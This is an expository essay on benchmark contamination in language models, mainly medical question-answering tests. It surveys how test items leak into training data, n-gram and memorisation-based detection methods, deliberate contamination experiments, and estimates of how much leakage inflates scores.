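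When a search finds a benchmark question in a text collection, the answer is usually there too. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for very large text collections and looked up items from 24 benchmarks. They then used a language model to classify the items they found almost word for word. In DCLM-baseline, a collection of filtered web pages, 82.6% of these items appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format and another 2.1% with the answer in ordinary prose. A further 10.9% had the question without the answer, and 1% were false matches. In an unfiltered web crawl from early 2025, the share without an answer was 30.2%.

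### The item, the memory of it and the medical fact

A test item is contaminated if it appears in a model's training data, and memorised if the model can reproduce it. A contaminated item isn't always memorised, because the model may be unable to reproduce any of it, or may reproduce the question's wording but not its answer. A model can also learn the fact an item tests from another source. For example, it can learn from a textbook that gout produces urate crystals without having been trained on the test question about a man with a swollen toe.

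The boundary of contamination is harder to draw when an examiner wrote the item from a particular textbook paragraph. Suppose the paragraph explains that gout often begins with sudden pain in the big toe at night, and that the joint fluid contains needle-shaped crystals of monosodium urate. A model trained on this paragraph will probably answer the item correctly. But the paragraph would help just as much with a newly written question about gout, so training on it is not contamination and does not inflate the model's accuracy figure.

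Now suppose the paragraph goes on to describe a 58-year-old man who woke with a painful right toe, and what the laboratory found in his joint. That is equivalent to the item with its answer, even though nobody wrote it as a question. Tests built from published cases have this problem throughout. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) presents a test set built from Eurorad, an online library of radiology cases. One of its cases has the title "Ureteropelvic junction laceration following blunt trauma", which gives away the diagnosis. A model trained on that page has been told what is wrong with this particular patient. (For a very rare disease the distinction nearly disappears, because any new question would have to draw on the same one or two case reports.)

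SQuAD, a reading test, consists of Wikipedia passages with questions about them. Xu and colleagues searched DCLM-baseline for a sample of the passages and found 40.1% of them almost word for word. Because they searched for the passages, this figure doesn't show how many answers had leaked. The test supplies the passage anyway, so earlier training on it helps a model much less than training on the questions and answers would.

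### How items get into training data

The simplest way for a test question to enter training data is through a web crawl of the site where it first appeared. Once a benchmark is released, more copies appear as other quizzes reuse its questions and papers and blogs quote them as examples. Xu and colleagues found no close matches for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in two older text collections, but they found four of its 448 questions in a crawl from early 2025.

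A search of one collection is a poor guide to a model trained on another, because collections differ a great deal in what they contain. The same search matched 2.7% of the SQuAD passages in one 2025 crawl and 33.0% in another. It matched 27.7% of questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU in DCLM-baseline, but 13.5% and 9.0% in the two crawls. The project's figures also changed as it grew. The early version covered 46 terabytes, and no collection in it contained more than 5.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The published version, *Infini-gram mini*, covers 83 terabytes and reports up to 74.2%.

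Fine-tuning is a more direct route to contamination. Developers train a general model further on a smaller set of examples, which for medical models are often examination questions with worked answers. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fine-tuning set for Med-PaLM 2, Google's 2023 medical model, included the training questions of both MedQA and MedMCQA. Those questions are intended for training, but using them causes contamination if some are near copies of test questions, which can easily happen when both come from the same practice sites.

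Before training, Agha and Anwar (2026), in *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, compared 30,058 candidate rows of medical training data with 16,303 questions from ten public test sets and removed 4,015 rows (13.4%) for overlap. Nearly all of these came from two sources, with 2,642 from a set of worked answers to USMLE questions and 1,369 from MedReason. They also repeated rows from some sources to give those sources more weight in training, but only after the removal, so no row they had caught as contaminated was repeated.

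Only 188 of the removed rows (0.6% of the candidates) matched a test question exactly. The others shared at least one run of 13 words with a test question. "A 45-year-old man comes to the physician because of a 2-week history of" is 13 words long and could open many unrelated questions. The 13.4% therefore probably overstates how many test items were in the set. The loose rule still makes sense for cleaning training data, because deleting an unrelated row does little harm, while leaving in a test question can spoil the result. Agha and Anwar also acknowledge that they could clean only their own data. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which came out after the benchmarks and may already have been trained on the test questions.

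### Searching for shared runs of words

A run of n consecutive words is an *n-gram*, and most searches for contamination count how many n-grams an item shares with the training text. An item of L words contains L − n + 1 of them, so the overlap is

η = (number of the item's n-grams found in the training text) / (L − n + 1)

The question "Which crystals would the joint fluid of this patient contain?" has ten words and therefore seven 4-grams. Suppose a web page about another patient says, "The pathologist saw needle-shaped crystals in the joint fluid of this patient." Three of the seven 4-grams (43%) match, namely "the joint fluid of", "joint fluid of this" and "fluid of this patient". The question counts as contaminated if one shared 4-gram is enough, but not if half of them must match. None of its 7-grams match.

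Researchers use very different rules to decide whether a test item is contaminated. In 2020, OpenAI flagged a test item for GPT-3 if it shared a 13-gram with the training data or, for shorter items, if the whole item appeared there. Xu and colleagues use stretches of 50 characters, one starting at each word. They class an item as clean if fewer than 20% of the stretches occur in the collection, and as "dirty" if at least 80% do. Very short questions still produce false matches. For example, the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also turned up in an unrelated web dialogue.

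Google could search Med-PaLM 2's training data, at least for the general model it was built on. Singhal and colleagues counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or at least 512 consecutive characters, appeared in any training document. They left out the answer options because websites order and format these differently. A question therefore counted even if it appeared without an answer. The table gives four of their nine test sets.

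| Test set | Overlapping questions | Accuracy on overlapping questions (%) | Accuracy on the others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 91.7 | 85.3 |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 75.0 | 70.5 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| MMLU college medicine | 47 of 173 (27.2%) | 91.5 | 78.6 |

The model did better on overlapping questions in six of the nine sets, but only the MedMCQA difference, 4.6 points (95% interval 1.3 to 7.7), was too large to put down to chance. Overlapping questions made up 21.4% of MedMCQA, so if they were otherwise no easier than the rest, the overlap added about one point to the score (0.214 × 4.6). The MedQA comparison is useless because 12 overlapping questions are too few to detect a difference of any plausible size.

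Singhal and colleagues call their rule conservative, which is true for short questions but not for long ones. A dozen-word MedMCQA question counts as overlapping if those words appear together anywhere in the training data. But if somebody changes one word in the middle of a 700-character case, neither half contains 512 matching characters, and the rule misses the copy. When the researchers cut the limit to 120 characters, the overlap for MedQA rose twelvefold, to 11.15%, while the overlap for medical genetics rose only from 48% to 56%. The differences in accuracy stayed similar.

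The researchers also couldn't tell which of the matching documents contained the answer, since pages give answers in so many forms. Recall would help most on questions that appeared with their answers, so counting them together with questions that appeared without answers may hide a larger effect.

### What the 99.21% figure means

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) report the highest contamination figure for MedQA. They searched Dolma 1.6, an open collection of 3.1 trillion tokens, for 8-grams from MedQA's questions and put contamination at 99.21% of the test questions, or all but ten. The figure for MedMCQA's development and test questions was 34.13%.

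The description of the search omits how many of a question's 8-grams had to match. If one was enough, we can learn very little from the result. The phrase "is brought to the emergency department because of" is an 8-gram, and "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" contains two. Any medical text collection of that size will include such phrases.

Stock phrases alone could produce a pattern much like the one they found. Suppose that each 8-gram in a question has a 5% chance of being a phrase that occurs somewhere in Dolma anyway, and treat the 8-grams as independent. A question with k of them then has at least one match with probability

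1 − 0.95ᵏ

If each 8-gram independently had a 5% chance of matching text in Dolma, a 100-word case, which has 93 8-grams, would have a 99.2% chance of at least one match. A 12-word question, which has five, would have a 23% chance. A one-match rule would therefore flag almost all the long MedQA questions as contaminated, and far fewer of the short MedMCQA questions, even if Dolma contained none of them.

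The 5% is only a guess, and neighbouring 8-grams are far from independent. The calculation also doesn't explain why only 86.92% of MedQA's training questions matched, since stock phrases should be about as common there as in the test questions. Some of the test questions may really be in Dolma, perhaps because people copy test sets more often than training sets.

But a model that had memorised the MedQA questions should do well on them, and the one model in the study whose developers trained it only on Dolma did badly. OLMo-1.7-7B answered 31.22% of the study's MedQA questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. It scored higher, 40.90%, on MedMCQA, which had about a third of the reported contamination. This model had not retained many of the answers, whatever the collection contained.

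Cirkel and colleagues correctly describe the 99% figure as a result of 8-gram screening in a collection that stands in for real training data. The figure does not show that 99% of MedQA's test questions were in the training data of GPT-4 or any other commercial model, let alone that those models memorised them.

*MedPsy* (2026), the paper on a family of small medical models, reports lower contamination, at 0.24% for MedQA and 11.48% for MMLU's health questions. As with Med-PaLM 2, the overlap is far higher for MMLU than for MedQA. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same matching rule and search the same text, which they rarely do.

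Searches for matching text miss rewording. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even a change of capital letters defeats their exact matching. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on semantic duplicates, which n-gram filters let through. Finding them requires a program to rank training texts by how close they are in meaning to a test question, and then a person or another model to judge whether the closest ones pose the same problem. Cirkel and colleagues point out that rephrasing can make contamination harder to detect without making it irrelevant.

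### Tests that need no training data

With most commercial models, outsiders can only test what the model can reproduce. The table describes three such tests. In a fourth, Nananukul and Kejriwal had models rebuild the question from its answer options.

| Test | Procedure | Meaning of a positive result | Meaning of a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Give the model the first half of a question and compare its continuation with the real second half | After a long and nearly exact match, the model has almost certainly memorised the question, though perhaps not the answer | The model did not recite the text; it may still have been in the training data |
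| Masked option | Hide one of the wrong options and have the model fill it in | After an exact match on unusual wording, the model has probably memorised the item; a predictable option proves little | The model did not recall that option; it may still recall the correct answer |
| Item order | Compare the probability the model assigns to the benchmark in its published order with the probabilities of shuffled orders | The training data very probably included the benchmark in that order | The training data may still include single items, or copies in another order |

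The best-known completion test is MELD, short for "memorization effects Levenshtein detector", which the researchers behind *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* devised. It relies on the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If the longer text has N characters, a simple measure of similarity is

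1 − d / N

Turning "fever and cough" into "fever and chills" takes five single-character changes, and the longer phrase has 16 characters, so the similarity is 69%. Two short medical phrases can therefore be quite similar by coincidence, but a 95% match over several lines is much less likely to be coincidental.

GPT-4 reproduced SQuAD questions with 99% overlap in 17% of attempts. For the USMLE sample and practice questions, it never reached 50% overlap. The researchers stress that the USMLE questions may still have been in GPT-4's training data. One of the two USMLE sets was freely available on the web, so the result may only show that models don't always reproduce published text.

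"Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" describes MELD as having high precision but unknown recall. Precision is the share of flagged questions that were in the training data, and recall is the share of questions in the training data that the test flags. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions were in the training data and the test flags only 40 of those. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. Of the 960 questions it didn't flag, 360 (37.5%) were also in the training data, only slightly below the 40% in the full set. Without knowing the recall, we can't tell how much a negative result lowers the chance that a question was in the training data.

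Scores on this test are easier to interpret with a baseline from text that no model has seen. *MedFact* (2025) comes close to providing one with a completion test on Chinese medical texts from a private collection, but it uses a different measure, the overlap of single words on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine models all scored below 0.155. *Medical thinking with multiple images* measured character-level similarity with a variant of MELD and found typical values of 20% to 24% for seven models, with no item reaching 50%. But its radiology cases are public, so these values can't be used as a baseline for unseen text.

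### Recitation by open and commercial models

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, ran MELD on eight medical datasets. OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%, about the same as in the radiology test. Three open models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) scored substantially higher. On MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, some of them reproduced question texts with over 95% of the characters correct.

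Those near-exact matches are strong evidence that the open models had memorised the questions. Moderately high similarity scores are weaker evidence of memorisation. The researchers read the high-similarity cases in MedMCQA and MedExQA, another set of medical questions, and attributed some to standard terminology that any competent continuation would contain.

The low scores for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues based their main comparisons on these models because they consider them the least likely to be contaminated. That treats a negative result as evidence of clean training data, but the test can't provide such evidence because its recall, the share of contaminated cases it detects, is unknown. MMLU questions are so common on the web that OpenAI's crawls presumably collected many of them. The company may have filtered them out. It may also have trained its models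 not to recite long texts, in which case they could still have stored the answers.

### Two methods, 13.8% and 72.5%

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) applied two methods to the same 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, and got figures that seem to contradict each other.

For the first, they entered the start of each question in a web search and read the text snippets of the top five results. They counted a question as contaminated if the snippets contained more than 30% of its 8-grams as well as the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this test. They call this a lower bound on exposure, since five snippets are a tiny part of the web. It also isn't strictly a measure of contamination, because a page found by a search today may not have been in any model's training data.

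The second method tested six models directly. In one task, the model saw the question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and had to fill in the missing option. In the other, it had to restore the longest substantial word in the question. The researchers flagged a question if the model produced at least half the words of the hidden option or exactly the missing word. On average they flagged 72.5% of the questions, and they concluded that models had memorised the vast majority of them.

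Correctly guessing a masked option is some evidence that a model has seen the question before, because a model that knows medicine can work out the right answer but usually not which wrong answers the examiner chose. But some wrong options are predictable. If a question about scurvy offers vitamins A, C and D and a hidden fourth choice, "vitamin K" is a sensible guess. It would count as a match even if the hidden option was "vitamin E", because one of the two words is the same. Missing words are often even easier to guess, because the rest of the sentence narrows them down.

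Reddy M and Karmakar compare their rates with random guessing, which they put at 5% for half the words of an option and near zero for an exact word. It would be better to compare them with rates on the same test using newly written questions. If models restored the missing word in 40% of those, only the excess over 40% would suggest memorisation. Without that control, the most informative figure is the share of hidden options that models reproduced exactly, which averaged 14.2%, though this includes some lucky guesses.

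The results for DeepSeek-R1 also suggest a scoring problem. It produced half the words of the hidden option for 76.6% of questions, more than any other model, but it never produced an exact option or missing word. The researchers interpret this as "distributed" memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote long answers, which can easily contain half the words of an option without matching it exactly. In another experiment in the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2% of MMLU questions correctly, whereas Shao and colleagues measured 95.3% on MMLU's medical subjects. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1 lowers the average flagging rate only slightly, to 71.7%.

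One percentage measures how often a search engine shows a question with its answer, and the other measures how often a model can fill a gap in the question, so the two don't conflict. Neither measures the share of MMLU in any model's training data.

### The order of the items

The order test avoids the problem of lucky guesses. People usually publish a benchmark as a file with the items in a fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to find item 12 more likely after item 11 than after item 300. The tester therefore computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file, shuffles the items, and computes it again many times. If k of the m shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original, the chance of such a result without contamination is

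p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns none of 999 shuffled orders as high a probability as the published order, p is 0.001. This is much stronger evidence than a few correct guesses, but it depends on the published order being arbitrary. If the file runs from easy to hard or groups questions by topic, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. The tester also needs the model's probabilities for the test text, which many commercial services don't provide. A positive result applies to the file as a whole, so it doesn't identify which items the model has memorised.

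None of these tests is suited to detecting semantic duplicates. A model that learned the gout answer from the message about somebody's father has not memorised the test item's wording or the order of items in the test file. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore expect memorisation tests to miss most of the effect, and search open training data instead.

A test that finds no contamination is even less reassuring for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated such models and found that most detection methods did little better than guessing (*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*).

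## How much contamination raises a score

Finding a test question in a model's training data doesn't show how many points it added to the score. The most direct way to measure that is to add test questions on purpose. Researchers train a model on text that includes some of the questions, then compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on questions they held back, or with the accuracy of a second model that never saw any of them.

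### Planting test items

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training text. MATH is a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model then wrote out solutions to the problems, and a program checked the final answers.

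Up to ten copies of the test problems in the training data made almost no difference. At about 100 copies, scores jumped close to their maximum. The gain came entirely from recall. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, which solved practically none.

A web crawl is unlikely to contain as large a share of one benchmark as these models' training text did with 100 copies. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training text and about 20% of the smallest model's.

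Even after training on a single copy, almost all the models fitted the correct solutions better than the researchers projected for any amount of clean training. This better fit rarely produced a correct answer, because a model reciting a solution has to reproduce the memorised text from beginning to end, sometimes for more than a thousand tokens.

In a multiple-choice test, the right option only has to become more probable than the wrong ones, so fewer copies are enough. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled the questions from seven such benchmarks, including MMLU. They inserted some questions into the training text between 4 and 144 times each, at random positions, and held back 10,000 others. They also removed near-duplicates, so that an inserted question couldn't give away the answer to one held back. The table gives the percentage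 of correct answers.

| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Including four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by more than 15. Bordt and colleagues estimate that one copy could add up to 3 points for the model with 774 million parameters.

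### Forgetting

These models all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers call "Chinchilla" after an earlier model. Developers now use far more text. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many per parameter. Further training on other text adjusts the same parameters again, so the effect of a planted question fades.

Bordt and colleagues measured how quickly further training removes the gain from contamination. In their smallest model, 12 copies of a test question raised accuracy by 18 points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount. In another run, they planted all the copies early and then trained on clean text equal to five times the Chinchilla amount. After that, even the questions with 144 copies had lost their advantage. They also added four copies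 of each question to the training text of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on those questions rose by 17 points, but 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of the gain, leaving about 2 points.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens of text. The experiment shared a training run with nine unrelated ones to save money, and interactions between them were found to be negligible. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19. The model of nearly the same size in the earlier study had gained 15 and 43 points. The newer model was trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of text, which probably accounts for most of the difference, although the two models also differ in design and training data.

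Score inflation from contamination can fade during training and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers exposed Qwen2.5 models to leaked mathematics and programming items during the first 500 steps of a training run. The gap between contaminated and clean models shrank as training continued. After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the gap widened again and exceeded 2 points in nearly every case. A test before post-training can therefore miss some of the inflation.

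Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. Models that had already trained on more than ten copies of the test solutions then assigned those solutions a lower probability than before. The models had learned some general method from the new problems and lost part of what they had memorised.

### Much larger models

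None of these experiments used a model close to the size of the leading ones, and there are reasons to expect both larger and smaller effects there. Larger models gain more from each copy. When Bordt and colleagues kept the training text at 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. But the largest models also train on far more text, which gives them longer to forget the copies. A strong model also has less to gain, because recall can only help with questions it would otherwise get wrong.

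Bordt and colleagues used the published training settings of large models to estimate forgetting. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so the contribution of early text fades even if nothing overwrites it. In the experiments, models forgot faster than expected from weight decay alone. On this basis, they conclude that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training.

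A model has less time to forget test questions that it sees near the end of training. Developers often save their best text for these later stages, and they may choose it with automatic quality filters. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found in *GAPERON* that such filters tend to score leaked benchmark questions very highly, so filtering could increase contamination late in training.

Godey and colleagues also deliberately contaminated their own models in the last stage of training. The MMLU score rose from 52.0% to 64.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 52.2% to 79.8% for one with 24 billion. Both scores stayed well below 100%, even though the models had trained on the test questions many times. The researchers suggest that the ordinary text in the training mix prevented complete memorisation. They had to make test questions 16% of the mix to bring the smaller model's average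 across benchmarks up to that of Qwen-2-7B, an ordinary competitor.

Developers' own estimates vary widely. According to Bordt and colleagues, Meta put the possible gain for Llama 3 at up to 14 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, while OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results. Meta based its estimate on which questions share runs of words with the training text. Those questions may also be easier or harder than the rest, so the estimate may partly reflect difficulty.

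### Duplicates in other words

The planted questions in these experiments were exact copies. In real training data, the same problem often appears in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such semantic duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3. They searched a 1% sample of the general text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes altogether. A language model checked the texts closest in meaning to each test item. It counted a text as a duplicate if learning to solve the problem in that text would be enough to solve the test item.

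They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. The MBPP result is unsurprising. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code will include.

The CodeForces figure is less certain, because the judge checked 100 or more candidates per problem and so had many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepted 1% of candidates, 63% of problems would appear to have a duplicate among 100. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The figure could also be too low, because the first judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate and the search skipped most of the general text. A more reliable figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems for which the single closest text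 was a duplicate.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran developers' published filters on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" half), and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark that they had not used for training. The table includes MuSR, which contains reasoning puzzles in story form, and ZebraLogic, which contains logic grids. Where the researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table gives the one with the best result on the seen half.

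| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Related benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
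| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves. Training on texts that were similar only in topic had almost no effect, so the gain depended on training texts that posed the same kind of problem. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained about half of that test word for word, an error its developers have since corrected.

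A second experiment used less contaminated data. The researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They fine-tuned three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, these models outscored models fine-tuned on clean data by 13 to 17 points on the items with duplicates and by 10 to 11 points on the other 125 items.

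The rate that Spiesberger and colleagues call natural is natural only for MBPP. They found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The 10 to 11 points are therefore the gain MuSR would show if it were as common in training data as simple Python exercises, not an estimate of how inflated MuSR scores are today. Part of the gain for Olmo 3 also arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of the run.

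### Gains on questions the model never saw

The model must have learned something that the questions have in common, such as the way clues are hidden in MuSR stories, because it also improved on the unseen half, and it can't have memorised questions that were not in its training data. The training examples also included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and part of the gain may come from imitating that reasoning.

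Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain on one benchmark "shallow generalization" when related benchmarks don't improve too. The evidence that the generalization is shallow is weak, though. Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the detective puzzles used as the comparison for MuSR, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up in its score. For MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the related benchmark by almost 12 points, which looks like real progress in programming.

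These gains also complicate the usual measure of inflation, which subtracts accuracy on equivalent unseen items from the reported score. After training on exact copies of half of MuSR, the model scored 87.9% on the seen half and 87.3% on the unseen half. By that measure the inflation is 0.6 points, even though the training had raised the score by more than 20. Both numbers are correct, because the model had become better at MuSR puzzles, including new ones. A score of 87% describes its accuracy on this narrow set of puzzles well, and would mislead only a reader who took it as a measure of reasoning in general.

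*GAPERON* reports that its 8-billion-parameter model's score on CareQA, a medical benchmark, rose from 39.4% to as much as 56.3% after the researchers deliberately trained the model on questions from other tests. They had kept CareQA itself out of the training mix. The leaked questions may have taught the model medical facts, or only how to handle multiple-choice questions, and we can't tell which from the score.

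### Rebuilding hidden medical questions

Outsiders can't plant anything in the training data of commercial models, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. In the most detailed recent study of this kind in medicine, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from Medbullets. They gave the models the ordinary test, had them reconstruct hidden questions from the options, and had them answer in their own words without seeing the options. They left PubMedQA out of the last two tests because its options are always "yes", "no" and "maybe".

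The best models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3%. A rebuilt question counted if another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged it to be the same question as the original, even if the wording differed. On average, the accepted versions recovered only 18.5% of the original's words, with rare words given more weight.

Results on Medbullets were similar. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 29.4% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 28.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.6%. Yet every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on Medbullets than on MedQA. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt almost the same share of the MedQA questions, 30.3%, so this kind of familiarity doesn't explain its higher score on MedQA.

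Across the twelve models in the main comparison, accuracy averaged 88.4% on the questions a model could rebuild and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the answer options, the figures were 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. In both tests, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high on the questions a model could rebuild, so the larger gap doesn't mean that memory matters twice as much without options. The gap in points is smaller with options because accuracy is closer to 100%.

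A rough estimate of inflation can be made by assuming that recall causes the whole gap. The inflation is then c(m − p), as before, where c is the share of questions the model rebuilds and m − p is the gap. For Qwen 3.7 Plus, the average gap of 7.4 points gives an inflation of 0.268 × 7.4 = 2.0 points, while the model's own gap of 6.0 points gives 1.6. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for some of the other models.

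| Model | Rebuilt (%) | Accuracy on rebuilt questions (%) | Accuracy on the others (%) | Implied inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 0.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 1.2 |

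The result is between 0.9 and 1.8 points for all twelve models. Weak models rebuild fewer questions but have larger gaps, and the two effects roughly cancel out. If that is right, contamination changes every model's score by a similar amount and rarely changes the models' ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses a different method and reaches the same conclusion for 47 public models on general benchmarks.

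The true inflation could be larger, because a model may recall an answer without being able to rebuild the question. If the test catches only half of the questions that Qwen 3.7 Plus recalls, the model recalls about 54% of all the questions. The recalled questions that the test misses are counted among "the others" and raise their accuracy, which is supposed to represent performance without recall. If the model gets 94% of all recalled questions right, its overall score of 89.6% implies an accuracy of only about 84.6% on the questions it doesn't recall, so recall inflates the score by about 5 points.

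But the inflation could be close to zero, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. If the four options are antidotes and one of them is acetylcysteine, any model that knows the subject could sensibly guess that the question is about paracetamol overdose. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked this by comparing different models on the same question. Models that could rebuild a question were hardly more likely to answer it correctly than models that couldn't (an odds ratio of 1.07, which chance could easily produce). So the gap of 7.4 points seems to come mainly from differences between questions. This comparison would miss recall if nearly all the models had memorised the same popular questions, including models that failed to rebuild them.

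Two further checks found little sign of memorization. Language models acting as raters read 120 accepted reconstructions and judged that 107 could come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. None reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, but this is weak evidence because the models had been instructed not to invent patient details. The researchers also gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions to complete. Naming the benchmark didn't bring the completions any closer to the original, and only 10 of 2,160 were nearly word for word. An inflation of 2 points or less fits this evidence best, though 5 points is still possible.

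### Answers and explanations

Recall may affect a model's answers more than its reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Medical experts wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and the researchers scored twelve models on their answers and on how many of those steps their explanations covered.

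A contamination test flagged 25.2% of the questions for Google's MedGemma-27B and 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.4% for GPT-4o. The researchers repeated the analysis on 200 questions they considered uncontaminated. Answer accuracy fell notably for a few models, including MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, while reasoning scores hardly changed for any model. Harder questions should have lowered accuracy for most models, so the pattern suggests contamination. But with 200 questions, the margin of error for a model like MedGemma-27B, which got 38.4% of the full set right, is nearly 7 points either way.

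The stable reasoning scores are easier to explain, because the experts wrote the reasoning steps for this benchmark and no model could have learned them from the public datasets. A model that had memorized only the correct option would gain a point for its answer but none for its explanation.

### Correcting a score with planted items

Developers could measure contamination in their own models by planting test items. Wei and colleagues propose that they "spike" the training data with some test items at known rates, chosen at random, and keep others out. The developer then measures the probability that the finished model assigns to the text of each group. These measurements calibrate a formula for estimating the chance that the model has memorised any other item, even one that got into the data by accident.

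A second estimate is also necessary, namely the chance that the model would have answered the item correctly without contamination. Another language model's confidence in the correct answer can supply it. Let uᵢ be the first estimate for item i, qᵢ the second, and yᵢ the actual result, 1 or 0. The corrected accuracy is the average over all items of

uᵢqᵢ + (1 − uᵢ)yᵢ

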